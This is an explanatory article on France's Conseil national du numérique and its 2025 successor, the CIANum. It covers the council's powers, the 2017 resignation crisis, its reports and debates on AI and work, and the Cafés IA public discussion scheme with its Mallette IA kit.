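# The Conseil national du numérique on AI: its reports, its notes and the Cafés IA

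## What is the Conseil national du numérique, and what replaced it in 2025?

The Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) was France's advisory council on digital policy from 2011 to 2025. Its unpaid members came mostly from business and research. They wrote opinions and reports on subjects such as online platforms, data protection and digital exclusion, and ran public consultations. In September 2025 the government turned the council into the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum). The CIANum's report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) came out in November 2026. The council has had no power to make rules or stop laws under either name.

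### Creation and powers

Under President Nicolas Sarkozy, Éric Besson, the minister for industry and the digital economy, asked the internet entrepreneur Pierre Kosciusko-Morizet what the council should do and who should sit on it. Kosciusko-Morizet's *Rapport relatif à la création du Conseil national du numérique* (2011) reached Besson in February, and the founding decree followed on 29 April. Around the same time, the government assured the deputy Francis Saint-Léger that the council would be fully independent and that the authorities would consult it on every draft law and regulation about the information society.

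The decree set up a narrower body. In *Question écrite n° 107989*, another deputy, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, asked the government to specify the new body's remit. According to the reply, published in February 2012, the council gave opinions on draft texts when the government asked for them, made its own recommendations for developing the digital economy, and contributed to thinking about the sector's future. Its opinions were only advisory. All eighteen members came from the industry: equipment makers, telecoms networks, software publishers, online retailers and social networks. In the council's first year, they dealt with matters that concerned the industry, including a proposed tax on online advertising and state support for young innovative companies.

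President François Hollande widened the council's remit at the end of 2012. *Décret no 2012-1400 du 13 décembre 2012* (Journal officiel, 2012) allowed it to take up any question about the effect of digital technology on society as well as on the economy. The council grew to thirty members, half of them women, and had to make its opinions public. Ministers could consult it on any digital bill but did not have to. The CIANum's *Note d'intention*, its statement of intent for 2025–2027, sums up the work since 2011 as three roles: questioning digital change, getting institutions, researchers, businesses and citizens to talk to one another, and proposing public policy.

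The influence of the council's opinions varied a good deal. In *Question écrite n° 65376*, from September 2014, the opposition deputy Lionel Tardy reviewed four recent ones. He found that lawmakers had broadly followed the council on a bill against prostitution but had disregarded it on digital freedoms in the military programming law, on illegal online content in the bill on equality between women and men, and on one article of a counter-terrorism bill. He asked whether the government meant to keep a body it seemed increasingly inclined to do without. Tardy chose the four cases himself, so they don't measure how often lawmakers followed the council, but they do show that lawmakers could disregard the advice of a consultative body.

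### "Ambition numérique" and the law for a digital republic

The government answered Tardy in December 2016, after more than two years. Its main evidence was a consultation called "Ambition numérique" ("digital ambition"), which is still the best example of the council's influence before AI came to dominate its work.

Prime Minister Manuel Valls commissioned the consultation in September 2014. From October to February the CNNum collected contributions on an online platform and held events in Lille, Strasbourg, Bordeaux and Nantes. It split the subject into twenty-six consultations under four themes: growth and innovation, fairness in the digital environment, the state's own digital transformation, and changes in society. For each consultation, it published a summary of the main disagreements and possible courses of action, and invited further comment. By its own count it received 17,678 contributions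 from about 5,000 participants. Benoît Thieulin, the council's president, handed Valls a report with seventy recommendations on 18 June 2015. Valls announced the government's digital strategy at the same ceremony, so ministers must have settled it without waiting for the finished report.

The *loi pour une République numérique* (law for a digital republic) followed in 2016. The government wrote in its reply to Tardy that it had taken up many of the report's proposals when drafting the bill and the strategy. It named four: people's control over their personal data, a duty of fairness for online platforms, net neutrality (the rule that network operators treat all traffic alike) and better access to digital services. The government also consulted the CNNum on the draft in October 2015, and the council welcomed in its opinion the large place given to open data, the release of public-sector data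 for anyone to reuse.

The reply is limited evidence, because the government was defending a council whose work it had commissioned, and it listed themes without tying any of them to an article of the law. CNNum's *Rapport d'activité du Conseil national du numérique 2017* (2018) credits the council with initiating the consultation, while the government credits the Prime Minister. Still, three of the four opinions Tardy counted, all on bills already under way, had no effect, and the council seems to have had far more influence when a government had asked the question itself and had not yet settled the contents of its bill.

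### Independence, and the crisis of December 2017

The council's legal texts have long stated that it forms its opinions independently, but it depends on the state for nearly everything else. Under the 2012 decree, the President appointed members proposed by the digital minister, who also provided the secretariat and covered the running costs. The Prime Minister took over the appointments in December 2017, although CNNum's *Rapport d'activité du Conseil national du numérique 2018* (2019) reports that the junior minister for digital affairs chose that year's thirty members.

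In 2017 the CNNum had a staff of eleven and a budget of €86,953. By 2020, according to its *Bilan de mandature 2018*, it again had a staff of eleven, with an operating budget of €106,798. These budgets were too small to cover eleven salaries, so the state presumably paid the staff from another budget.

Doubts about the council's political neutrality arose early. The deputy Julien Aubert (2014), in *Question écrite n° 68946*, pointed out that Thieulin's agency had run the digital campaign of Ségolène Royal, the Socialist candidate for president in 2007. The government replied almost a year later, citing the appointment rules and Thieulin's recognised expertise. Thieulin's successor, Mounir Mahjoubi, became president of the council in February 2016 and left in January 2017 to join Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign. By May he was the minister for digital affairs, and the council was attached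 to his office.

Marie Ekeland, a venture capitalist, took over as president on 11 December 2017 with twenty-nine other new members, including the rapper Axiom and Rokhaya Diallo, a journalist and anti-racism campaigner who had described France as institutionally racist. Both Mahjoubi and the Prime Minister had approved the list, according to Mediapart's *France's digital affairs advisory agency members resign in race row*, which cites reporting by *The Guardian*. Far-right commentators attacked the appointments, the conservative party Les Républicains published an open letter, and some politicians on the left objected to Diallo too. Within days Mahjoubi asked for a new list of names, arguing that the council needed "serenity", as quoted in BBC's *Row over French anti-racist lands minister in mess* (2017).

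Ekeland resigned on 19 December, and most of the council resigned with her. *Black journalist's sacking sparks race row in France* (Lee, 2017) reports that all but four of the thirty members had gone by the next day; other accounts put the number of resignations higher.

Mahjoubi argued that the quarrel had made everyone forget what the council was for. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Marie Ekeland claque la porte du Conseil national du numérique* (2017) quotes him as saying that it had to be close to the government to guide it, and was not "a force of opposition". Ekeland answered that the country did not want to hear dissenting voices. In her resignation letter, she added that the way the government appointed and ran the council was confusing and could not guarantee its independence.

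Mahjoubi has a point, since a council with no binding powers achieves little if ministers stop listening. But he had approved the same people a week earlier, and they had not yet published anything for him to object to, so only the political pressure had changed. Ekeland's diagnosis therefore looks right on the narrow question of membership, because the government could remake the council at will and the members' only response was to leave. Their departure left the council without members for more than five months, while its permanent staff kept working on government missions.

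A new council of thirty members took office at the end of May 2018 under Salwa Toko, the founder of an organisation that encourages girls to go into technology. That August, Parliament passed a law adding two deputies and two senators, chosen by the presidents of their chambers. These four were the first full members the government did not choose. The council also wrote protections for itself into its *Règlement intérieur et charte éthique du Conseil national du numérique* (2018), which allowed a majority of members to take up any digital subject unasked, the council to turn down a government request for lack of means, and five dissenting members to ask to publish their own opinion.

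Toko's council acted independently after the crisis, even though the power of appointment had not changed hands. It campaigned against the government's plan for voluntary social charters between delivery or ride-hailing platforms and their workers, and it opposed a governing-party deputy's bill on online hate speech. The Constitutional Council later struck down parts of both laws.

### The change of 2025

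The last CNNum took office in February 2021, the date of its press file, *Renouvellement du Conseil national du numérique* (2021). Its co-chairs were Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, who then ran the bank Crédit du Nord, and the entrepreneur Gilles Babinet. At a hearing that May, published as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021), Mercadal-Delasalles told deputies that the members, who included philosophers, psychologists and linguists, wanted to take a "step aside" from the race to deploy digital tools and study what those tools did to people. She warned that they would not directly tackle platform regulation or digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on), because the state already had experts for that.

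Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced the CNNum's successor on 12 June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, she justified it by the spread of AI through every sector and a changed geopolitical situation. Babinet moved to a government mission to spread the Cafés IA, the free public discussions of AI that the CNNum had started.

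The new co-chairs, Guillaume Poupard and Anne Bouverot, had both held senior state posts. Poupard had headed ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and was now deputy head of Docaposte, the French post office's digital-services subsidiary. Bouverot had been the President's special envoy for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Before that, she co-chaired the government's commission on AI, and *Revamped National Digital Council Tackles Major AI Challenges* lists her as co-author of the commission's March 2024 report.

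Chappaz presented the members on 23 July, the date given in 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Serena Villata appointed member of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The decree came on 4 September and the formal appointments on 8 September. On its page *The AI and Digital Council*, the CIANum breaks its seventeen seats down into:

- the two co-chairs;
- eight experts from business, universities, the public sector or civil society;
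- one representative each of the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE, the constitutional assembly of organised civil society), the government's council of economic advisers and the national committee on digital ethics;
- two deputies and two senators.

The experts include François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, and Serena Villata, who works on AI at the Université Côte d'Azur. The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique lists four parliamentarians: Paul Midy, Virginie Duby-Müller, Patrick Chaize and Colombe Brossel.

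| Council from | Total seats | Of which parliamentarians | Who appoints the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 18 | 0 | President of the Republic |
| 2013 | 30 | 0 | President of the Republic |
| 2018 | 34 | 4 | Prime Minister |
| 2021 | 21 | 4 | Prime Minister |
| 2025 | 17 | 4 | Prime Minister |

The council has halved in size since 2018, and parliamentarians now hold nearly a quarter of the seats. Other institutions also have seats, which they did not in 2021. The remaining ten places, including those of the co-chairs, are for people chosen in their own right.

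Legally, the CIANum is the same institution under a new name, because the government amended the December 2017 decree instead of replacing it. Its tasks are close to those of 2018: advising the government, helping to form France's positions in Europe and internationally, and issuing its own opinions. The definition of its field now includes AI alongside digital technology. As before, members serve two-year terms without pay, the council sits under the digital minister, and its opinions are not binding. The secretariat works from the Direction générale des entreprises, the economy ministry's directorate for business. The rules now require at least three full meetings a year, whereas the 2018 rules called for one a month.

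Under the 2018 rules, the council's leadership could ask a member to step back because of incompatible professional, activist or voluntary work, but the full council made the decision. The undated charter of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique lets the co-chairs make the same request and doesn't mention a vote. A dispute like the one over Diallo in 2017 could therefore begin inside the council, with the two co-chairs, whom the Prime Minister appoints.

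The larger shift is in what the council means to work on. The CIANum gives itself three aims for 2025–2027:

- to analyse the economic and social changes that digital technology and AI bring, above all in work and employment, and to find practical routes to greater digital sovereignty;
- to respond to public concerns about education, the attention economy, reliable information, culture and intellectual property, with the protection of children online as a particular priority;
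- to argue for digital technology that is inclusive and environmentally sustainable.

The first aim now includes sovereignty, which Mercadal-Delasalles had left to the state's own experts. The proposals promised in the statement are to be "concrete and operational", whereas the 2021 council had offered a different perspective.

The CIANum continued the earlier council's practice of consulting the public. Between 9 December 2025 and 12 January 2026, it asked people online what it should work on, and 6,122 took part. Among economic subjects, 61% picked dependence on non-European companies and 54% picked changes in work and employment, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, in *Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2026). Respondents were unevenly spread across occupations, with 45% managers and professionals and 0.4% manual workers. They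 also asked the council to publish its reports systematically and to stay independent of politicians and private companies.

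## What did the CNNum's reports, notes and podcasts say about AI?

The CNNum published its first long study of AI in March 2017, when the main public worry was that machines would destroy jobs. In later work, it asked who should decide whether and how to use a new technology. By February 2025, when it held a public debate just before the Paris AI summit, the council had settled on the view that AI is a matter of collective choice, and that citizens and workers should have a say before anyone deploys a system that affects them.

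### AI and jobs in 2017

The junior ministers for digital affairs and for research asked for the 2017 study, according to the Conseil national du numérique's *Le CNNum poursuivra ses travaux sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2017). The council wrote it with France Stratégie, a policy-analysis body attached to the Prime Minister. The study was part of France IA, an exercise to draw up a national AI strategy. France IA had begun only in January, according to France Stratégie's press release on the study (2017). In *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l’intelligence artificielle*, Hindi, Janin and colleagues (2017) admitted that the short timetable let them shed only a little light on the subject.

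They argued that AI would transform far more jobs than it eliminated, provided that France prepared for it. They set aside as unrealistic any scenario in which machines took over all productive work, and took no position on a universal basic income. Instead of asking which occupations would vanish, they proposed examining each task:

- Is the technology advanced enough to do it?
- Does it call for narrow or broad mental abilities?
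- Would society accept its automation?
- Does it need emotional intelligence?
- Does it need complex manual work?

In 2017, the council's first recommendation was a national consultation, with an online platform and local debates, that would involve the public employment service, training bodies, regions and unions. It also wanted more training throughout working life, wider access to public data, and help for companies to adopt AI. It warned that France could lose its economic independence if digital activity kept concentrating in a few large platforms. The council saw no great tension between consultation and faster adoption.

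In the study, Hindi and colleagues placed most of AI's value in training data because developers were publishing their algorithms openly. That premise has held up poorly, since the leading companies later kept their strongest models proprietary.

The study's clearest link to later policy is its staff. In September 2017 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, gave the deputy and mathematician Cédric Villani a six-month mission on AI. Four of the six people on Villani's team came from the CNNum. They were Yann Bonnet, its secretary-general, and three of the study's four rapporteurs. France Stratégie examined the question of employment in *Intelligence artificielle et travail* (Benhamou and Janin, 2018), which Mahjoubi and the labour minister had requested.

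### The case for debating first

The members of the Conseil national du numérique who took office in 2021 set out to study what digital tools did to people. For *Civilisation numérique*, published in February 2022, the council interviewed the legal scholar Alain Supiot, who compared the digital revolution to the second industrial revolution. Artificial lighting had removed the limit that darkness placed on the working day, and Supiot asked which new institutions a change of similar size would require today. In response, the council called for a public debate.

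The philosopher Anne Alombert, a council member, explained the reasoning in an interview with the Conseil national du numérique (2022) that October, a month before ChatGPT launched. She argued that every technical choice is political and so should be made democratically, but that technology now moves so fast that it can cut short people's ability to think and decide together.

Four other members applied the idea to the workplace in the Conseil's *Humains et machines* (December 2022), proposing ten ways to give workers more control over their digital tools. They wanted employers to involve workers as early as possible in designing a tool, to study its likely effects beforehand, including on relations within teams, and to keep collecting workers' experience of it afterwards. They also asked for clearer rights against digital surveillance. One of the four, the sociologist Dominique Pasquier,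 pointed out that manual workers often have no individual bargaining power, which is a good reason to make consultation a duty rather than leave it to each manager.

Meanwhile, the council had taken its call for debate around the country. From May 2022 its staff emailed community workspaces, youth centres, festivals and holiday camps under the subject line "On vient chez vous ?" ("Shall we come to you?"), and let the hosts choose the format. With two permanent staff and about €10,000, they made more than fifty trips to nearly forty *départements* in a year, according to the press kit for the council's *Itinéraires numériques* (2023). They met schoolchildren, teachers, jobseekers, pensioners, local politicians and people who teach digital skills. In Sainte-Foy-la-Grande people discussed online abuse, and in La Réole they discussed isolation and public services that had moved online. A parent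 in Mulhouse was terrified of what screens would do to his children. AI was a small part of this. *Itinéraires numériques*, the book by Manenti and Magnes that came out of the tour, mentions it mainly as an example of speed, with ChatGPT growing from 57 million users to more than 100 million in a month.

The book, subtitled *Le temps du débat* ("time for debate"), argues that digital tools spread before people have had time to understand them. People can't act on what they don't understand, and they begin to understand it by talking about how it affects them. That discussion has to leave room for emotion. Manenti and Magnes draw on the political scientists Loïc Blondiaux and Christophe Traïni, who hold that experts are as emotional as anyone else but express their emotions in accepted ways, while institutions dismiss the louder emotions of people with less schooling. A debate limited to technical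 and legal points would therefore shut out many of the people the technology affects.

The council drew two main demands from the tour. First, it wanted the state to listen before deploying a tool. Arguments about Parcoursup, the university admissions platform, and about the algorithms that allocate benefits had started once the systems already existed, whereas earlier listening could change a design or lead the state to drop a project. Second, it called for a public service of "popular education" in digital technology. Popular education is the French tradition of learning outside school through associations and community groups. Jean Cattan, the council's secretary-general, thought this learning should be compulsory, like reading and arithmetic, though not confined to schools.

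The tour is weak evidence. Manenti and Magnes claim no scientific or statistical rigour for it, the hosts had all chosen to take part, and the council had called for a national debate before the tour began. The meetings do show that people will talk about technology when someone comes to ask them. But a year of single visits could hardly show whether talking gave them any control over it.

Nicolas Roussel, who ran the Bordeaux centre of the national computer-science institute Inria, applied the approach to engineers in an interview of 5 October 2022, which the book reprints. He wanted specialists to accept being told that nobody wanted their invention, and to start from what people needed, with or without digital technology. In the Conseil national du numérique's *Les conseils de Nicolas Roussel*, he later advised people running discussions to be content with an audience of five, not to impose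 the topics, and to let the conversation drift. He and Raphaël Dupin also gave the council a joint interview on explaining AI to the public, "Quels dispositifs de vulgarisation pour comprendre l’intelligence artificielle ?".

### The morning of 7 February 2025

The CNNum's *IA : la voie citoyenne* ("AI: the citizens' way") is the fullest statement of its views on AI. It is Hubert Guillaud's edited transcript of a morning of debates three days before the Paris summit, when the CNNum and the CESE invited unions, associations, officials and members of the public into the CESE's main chamber. The organisers had asked some people to testify, and then opened each debate to the floor.

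They began with the results of a consultation for the summit, which the council had launched with the participation platform Make.org, the think tank The Future Society, Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure. More than 11,000 people took part. According to Axel Dauchez, the president of Make.org, they were fairly open to AI, even in medical diagnosis, but most wanted humans to keep making the decisions. They also objected to using AI merely to streamline public services. Constance Bommelaer de Leusse, of the École normale supérieure, said the public and the experts agreed on most points, which she took as a sign that citizens have good instincts. She may be right, but it is easy to agree that humans should decide, and that agreement doesn't settle which systems a ministry should give up or how much slower a service may become so that a person can check each case.

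#### Automated decisions in public services

Didier Minot described what can happen when staff don't check automated decisions in time. In 2022 his association, Changer de Cap, asked its contacts about their problems with the family-benefit offices, the CAF. It expected about ten replies and received what he called an avalanche of cries for help. Minot said that software pays claimants automatically as long as their income and circumstances stay the same. If one piece of data is missing, it sends a standard letter and suspends the payments. A member of staff should look at the file within 48 hours, but because of job cuts this can take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the claimant gets neither money nor an explanation. People whose circumstances change often, such as single mothers and workers in unstable jobs, are the most exposed.

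The council also heard from Soizic Pénicaud and Estelle Hary, whose group, the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, had listed 72 algorithms in use in the French administration. Only 4% had a published internal evaluation, and only three had a published budget. They added that the list can't show how many algorithms the state uses in all, because the administration keeps no complete public record.

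Thomas Fournaise, a data scientist, disagreed with the direction of the debate. He recalled that school admissions ran on paper in 1998, and families knew no better then why a school had turned them down. He argued that nobody asks a hammer to be democratic, and that people who call for "ethical AI" risk excusing the humans who set the rules. He was right that opacity is older than software, but his point supports the council's case more than he seemed to think, because if officials choose the criteria, the public can reasonably ask to discuss them. Gabrielle du Boucher, speaking for the office of the Défenseur des droits, the public ombudsman, called for a legal right to an explanation of every individual decision that an algorithm helps to make. The European AI regulation provides this right only for high-risk systems.

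Rennes had tried a more permanent form of consultation in 2021, when it set up a citizens' council of about thirty people, drawn by lot, to work on digital questions. The council began working on AI in February 2023 and delivered a first report a year later. The CNNum presented the report in an article of 3 June 2024, "À Rennes, un rapport d’étonnement citoyen sur l’intelligence artificielle". The report was more a list of points to watch than a set of recommendations. Pierre Jannin, the city councillor in charge, said that a city must also account for what it does with such advice.

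#### AI at work

The testimony about work was more negative. Damien Robinet and Linda Sehili, of the union Solidaires Finances Publiques, described a €34.5 million data-analysis system that selects companies and individuals for tax audits. Tax officers used to choose cases from their knowledge of local businesses, but now work through lists from a central office. In 2022 the system prompted 52% of company audits, but those audits accounted for only 13.6% of the money claimed. The union took the gap as proof of weak results, though it could also arise if officers still selected the biggest cases themselves. To obtain modernisation funds, the tax administration had promised to cut 500 posts, a quarter of the staff who select cases. The union complained that nobody had consulted the staff or their representatives at any stage.

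The sociologist David Gaborieau has studied warehouses where a synthetic voice tells workers through a headset where to go and how many parcels to pick. The pace of work rose by 10 to 15%, accidents and work-related illness rose sharply, and workers lost most of their freedom to organise the job, although managers had promised more skilled work. The warehouses were hiring more people, which fits the council's 2017 forecast that work would change rather than disappear, but also shows that such change can leave workers worse off. The translator Margot Nguyen Béraud gave a similar account of her trade, where clients send machine translations for correction at rates 30 to 50% below normal.

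Some participants were hostile, but Alice Drahon thought that generative AI could help people learn faster and get better jobs if employers left them free to use the tools in their own way. Four unions had just released DIAL-IA, a kit to help managers and staff discuss AI before introducing it.

The closing proposals came mostly from the CESE. Erik Meyer, who had co-written its opinion on AI, repeated its call for a national agreement on AI between employers and unions, with consultation and an impact study before any company introduces a system. The anthropologist Stefana Broadbent wanted researchers and unions to study decisions made with AI as closely as her team had studied those of an operator in a nuclear power station. She had watched him decide how much boron to inject to slow the reaction, and when she asked how he knew, he tapped his nose. Her team then spent a long time finding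 out what he was actually responding to.

### Adoption, choice and power

Clara Chappaz had opened the morning with the government's case. She agreed that AI was a democratic and even a political question, not only one of competitiveness. But she wanted France to become a leading AI power, and argued that this would require its people to use the technology. They would not do so if it frightened or divided them, she argued, and public discussion would build the necessary trust.

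The minister and the council could agree on almost all of that and still disagree about the purpose of a debate. Chappaz wanted to find the conditions under which people would adopt AI, while the council wanted to leave open the possibility that they would decline it, at least for a given task. Make.org's next national consultation, *Dialogue national IA* (2025), was closer to the minister's approach. It asked 33,922 participants how AI could improve French people's lives while limiting the risks, which presupposed that people would use it. Still, the government had a serious concern that a country that holds back may end up dependent on those that did not. The council had shared this concern in 2017. At the CESE, an entrepreneur, Patrick Allard, asked what France was doing about American and Chinese dominance, but nobody answers him in the transcript.

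This is the weak point in the council's position, since a debate in Paris or Rennes doesn't give anyone control over a model built in California. But most of the morning's complaints were about decisions made in France. The benefit offices and the tax administration chose what to automate, and could have chosen differently no matter who wrote the software. Foreign companies must also follow the rules when they operate in France. Eric Delisle, of the data-protection authority (CNIL), cited the authority's €32 million fine in December 2023 against Amazon's French warehouse business for recording each worker's pauses and scanning speed in too much detail.

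But a public debate, unlike the CNIL, cannot impose fines. Minot's association had two years of publicity, including national television and *Le Monde*, and by his account the government did not change its position. In October 2024 fifteen organisations went to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to have the CAF's risk-scoring algorithm withdrawn. At France Travail, the national employment service, a union asked for a seat on the AI ethics committee and management refused. Citizens and workers seem to gain real influence only when a law, a regulator or a duty to negotiate obliges the other side to respond, so the CESE's proposals on consultation at work look more promising than another round of meetings. The council's approach has the least influence over chatbots that people choose to use themselves, because no employer or ministry makes a decision they could contest. There,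 a debate can change how people use the tools and perhaps build support for legislation.

Officials responded to this later work mostly with hearings and encouragement. During the 2023–2024 session, the Senate's foresight delegation heard the co-chair, Babinet, for its reports on AI in public services, according to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale. Chappaz praised the Cafés IA, which the council had started in 2024. They came closest to the public service of popular education that the council had asked for a year earlier.

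## How does a Café IA work, and how far has the scheme reached?

A Café IA is a free, informal group discussion about AI, open to people with no prior knowledge and led by a facilitator. The CNNum launched the scheme in 2024, after President Macron promised it €10 million. Most of the intended hosts are conseillers numériques, publicly funded advisers who help people use digital tools and services. By February 2026, more than 1,000 of them had taken a training course for hosts. The official figures don't show how many people have attended a Café IA or what they learned.

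### Where the scheme came from

In March 2024 the government's AI commission recommended a national plan to train people and make them more aware of AI, partly through continuing public debate. The armed forces ministry was already holding meetings it called Cafés IA. The CNNum could also draw on its experience of the *Itinéraires numériques* tour. After the tour, Manenti and Magnes listed conseillers numériques among the local people who could spread a shared digital culture. Caroline Dujardin's *Organiser un Café IA en milieu scolaire* also traces the format to science and philosophy cafés, where people discuss a subject informally with whoever turns up.

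Macron announced the funding on 21 May 2024, when he hosted AI researchers and entrepreneurs at the Élysée. According to Euronews' *Macron announces new investments in tech* (2024), the CNNum was to have €10 million for debates and "cafés" on AI throughout France, so that citizens would not be left behind. This was more than ninety times the council's operating budget in 2020, and a thousand times the cost of its tour. The French government's *L'IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d'innovation* (2024) puts AI funding in the France 2030 investment plan at nearly €2.5 billion, so the €10 million was equal to about 0.4% of it.

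The government had not yet worked out how to prepare the hosts. Eight days after the announcement, the deputy Paul Midy (2024) questioned the government in the Assemblée nationale. The minister replied that she wanted to start thinking with local authorities about how to improve the conseillers' AI skills.

It is unclear how much of the €10 million the council spent. Other budgets covered at least part of the cost, since the state pays for the hosts' training through the conseiller numérique programme. The Agence nationale de la cohésion des territoires (ANCT), the state agency that runs the programme, is also paying for 1,000 printed copies of the discussion kit.

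### Two hours with the Mallette IA

The kit, called the Mallette IA, contains cards, a board and instructions. Its full session is for four to ten people and lasts two hours:

| Minutes | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 15 | Names the AI systems around them |
| 20 | Goes through the history of AI |
| 15 | Plays a game about data |
| 15 | Plays a game about algorithms, based on a pancake recipe |
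| 40 | Debates a question on a card |
| 15 | Chooses an action to take |

Everyone can contribute to the first exercise, because even people who have never opened a chatbot have probably used a route planner or received a film recommendation. The history shows participants that AI is much older than ChatGPT.

The two games, one about algorithms and one about data, cover what a participant most needs to understand before the debate. An algorithm is a series of instructions carried out in order, like a pancake recipe, where changing the order of the steps or leaving one out changes the result. The comparison works better for a program that calculates a benefit payment than for a chatbot, because engineers don't write the rules by which a chatbot chooses its words. They write a training procedure, which adjusts the system to fit an enormous number of examples. The game about data is therefore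 essential, since a group that played only the recipe game could conclude that a programmer had decided each of the chatbot's answers in advance.

One of the debate cards is about bias in recruitment. A company might use the files of people it hired in the past to train software that sorts job applications. If its managers mostly hired men, the software may learn to favour applications that resemble men's. Removing the applicant's sex may not solve the problem, because a career break or the name of a sports club can give the same information.

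A group could easily agree that this is unfair, but deciding what the company should do instead is harder. Human recruiters are biased too, and software is easier to check in one respect, because the company can submit the same application thousands of times, changing only the name, and compare the results. But a popular program could turn down the same person at dozens of companies, while a prejudiced manager affects the vacancies at only one. Participants might want the company to drop the software, to use it only for arranging interviews, or to keep it and tell applicants how it works. Each option has drawbacks for somebody, and people who have recently looked for work will see some of them sooner than an expert would.

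The card also shows how difficult the facilitator's job is. The European AI regulation classes recruitment software as high-risk. This matters a good deal to the discussion, but few participants are likely to know it. A facilitator who isn't supposed to lecture has to decide whether and when to mention it.

In the last 15 minutes, the group chooses something to do. After this debate, a jobseeker might decide to ask employers whether they use software to read applications, or a parent might raise the subject with a teenager applying for a first job.

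The debate takes up only a third of the session. With ten people, each has an average of four minutes to speak. The foreword to the kit's booklet allows up to 20 people, more than the instructions do, and advises hosts not to go beyond 90 minutes. Following that advice means cutting half an hour from the full session, and with 20 people, each has an average of only two minutes to speak even if the debate isn't shortened. It would make more sense to cut the history than the debate, since people can read about the history at home.

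### Impartial, and still political

A Café IA has to be free and impartial. The facilitator should not give a lecture or promote one view of AI. The Conseil national du numérique had similarly advised people running discussions on digital subjects to make sure participants could speak without being judged and to treat every question as a good one.

Cattan, the council's secretary-general, nevertheless called the approach deeply political. That is compatible with impartiality if impartiality applies to the conclusions participants reach. The format still rests on the view that a pensioner or a warehouse worker can have a legitimate opinion on how France should use AI. If technical choices are political, as the council had long argued, a meeting that helps people recognise and discuss them is political too, even when the facilitator has no preference about the outcome.

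Hosts have interpreted the rules in different ways. In La Réunion, the association Artificial Intelligence Réunion planned four public sessions for about twenty people at most. Leader Réunion's *The new objectives of Artificial Intelligence Meeting* quotes the organisers as wanting to help people form their own opinion of AI and adjust how they use it, rather than convince them of its benefits or condemn it. Participants were there to question experts, which is closer to a traditional science café than to the session in the Mallette. The association also exists to promote European digital autonomy. That aim is legitimate, and the association could still run a fair discussion, but participants should know about it before they debate whether to use an American chatbot.

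### Training and reach

The hosts' course, "Animer un Café IA", lasts 17 hours over two and a half days. It teaches advisers to facilitate a discussion and use the Mallette. In March 2025 the ANCT was offering it to conseillers numériques at the state's expense and, with support from Microsoft, to 100 people doing similar work outside the programme.

After nine months, 760 advisers had taken the course and 220 people were on the list of hosts. Even if all 220 had taken the course, fewer than a third of the trained advisers had registered as hosts. Some of the others may have held sessions without registering, or taken the course to be better prepared for questions about AI. The course also counts towards advisers' compulsory continuing training, so they may take it without intending to host.

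Over the same nine months, advisers filed 55,000 activity reports that mentioned AI, or 2.4% of all the support they declared. ANCT's *Newsletter Ressourcerie #17* (2026) gives later figures of more than 1,000 advisers trained in a year and nearly 90,000 support sessions on AI.

These large numbers cover AI support of any kind, not Cafés IA specifically. An adviser who shows a retired man how to ask a chatbot for a recipe has given AI support, but has not held a group discussion. The number of AI support sessions rose by more than 60% between the two counts, while the number of trained advisers rose by roughly a third. The most likely reason is that more people were using chatbots and asking for help with them. That is a good reason to train advisers, but it is very weak evidence of how many people the Cafés IA have reached.

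The number of printed kits gives a rough idea of how many people the scheme could reach. According to ANCT's *Les actualités du dispositif Conseiller numérique* (2026), advisers could order one of the 1,000 copies in February 2026 for delivery in March. The programme's coordinators had priority, followed by advisers who had taken the course, then anyone else in the field who was interested. If hosts used every copy once a month with a full table of ten, they would reach at most 120,000 people a year. In a question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy put the number of French people who struggle with digital technology at 13 million, so small discussions can't reach most of them in any reasonable time.

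Organisers have therefore looked for larger formats. In spring 2025 the ANCT invited advisers to join the Marché de l'IA, a project by the association Latitudes to start public debates about AI at street markets in 100 communes. A market stall reaches people who would never sign up for a discussion of AI, but people who stop between errands are unlikely to talk long enough to get to the recruitment card.

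The most ambitious effort was the Semaine de l'IA pour Tous ("AI for All Week"), planned for 18 to 24 May 2026. Its organisers were La Mednum, a cooperative of organisations that teach digital skills, the Make.org Foundation and the Mission Café IA, the team now in charge of the scheme. They aimed to reach 50,000 people through 1,500 events, an average of 33 people per event. This is well above the maximum of 20 given in the Mallette's foreword, and reaching the same number of people at tables of ten would have required 5,000 sessions.

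With numbers like these, organisers will be tempted to give talks. One event in Lille was called a Café IA, but OpenAgenda's *Semaine de l'IA pour tous* describes a presentation that would explain what AI is, how it works and which tools can produce text and images. A clear introduction like this is fine, and many people would probably prefer one, but it's a different activity from the one the CNNum designed. A total that includes both would be a poor measure of how many people had taken part in a debate.

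Above all, the official figures do not measure results. Hosts could do so at little cost by asking participants the same few questions before the session and some weeks later: whether they can explain why a program might be biased, whether they have changed how they use AI, and whether they carried out the action they chose. Without such an evaluation, there is no way to tell whether a two-hour session works better than a good video.

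### Cafés IA in schools

Schools have adapted the format to their timetables. Dujardin, who handles AI and communications at the agriculture ministry's regional office in Brittany, suggests sessions of 45 to 90 minutes for pupils, parents or teachers. The sessions aim to encourage open discussion and critical thinking, and participants don't have to be experts to speak. A 45-minute session has time for little more than the debate from the Mallette.

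The Académie de Paris, the city's education authority, built on the idea with a session plan for school staff. It starts with a short video on what a Café IA is and 15 minutes of recorded talks, after which staff discuss what AI means for education. They then spend 10 minutes on the official rules for using AI in schools, and discuss how to change their school's digital charter. At the end, they list their training needs and the colleagues who can help.

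This version differs from the original because staff must listen to two presentations and work within rules the ministry has already set. It may still be the most useful variant, because staff have the authority to act on what they decide. A teacher who argues that pupils should declare chatbot use can see that rule in the charter a few weeks later. Participants in an ordinary Café IA can change their own habits, but they have no such charter to rewrite.

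### Criticism from hosts, and the question of promotion

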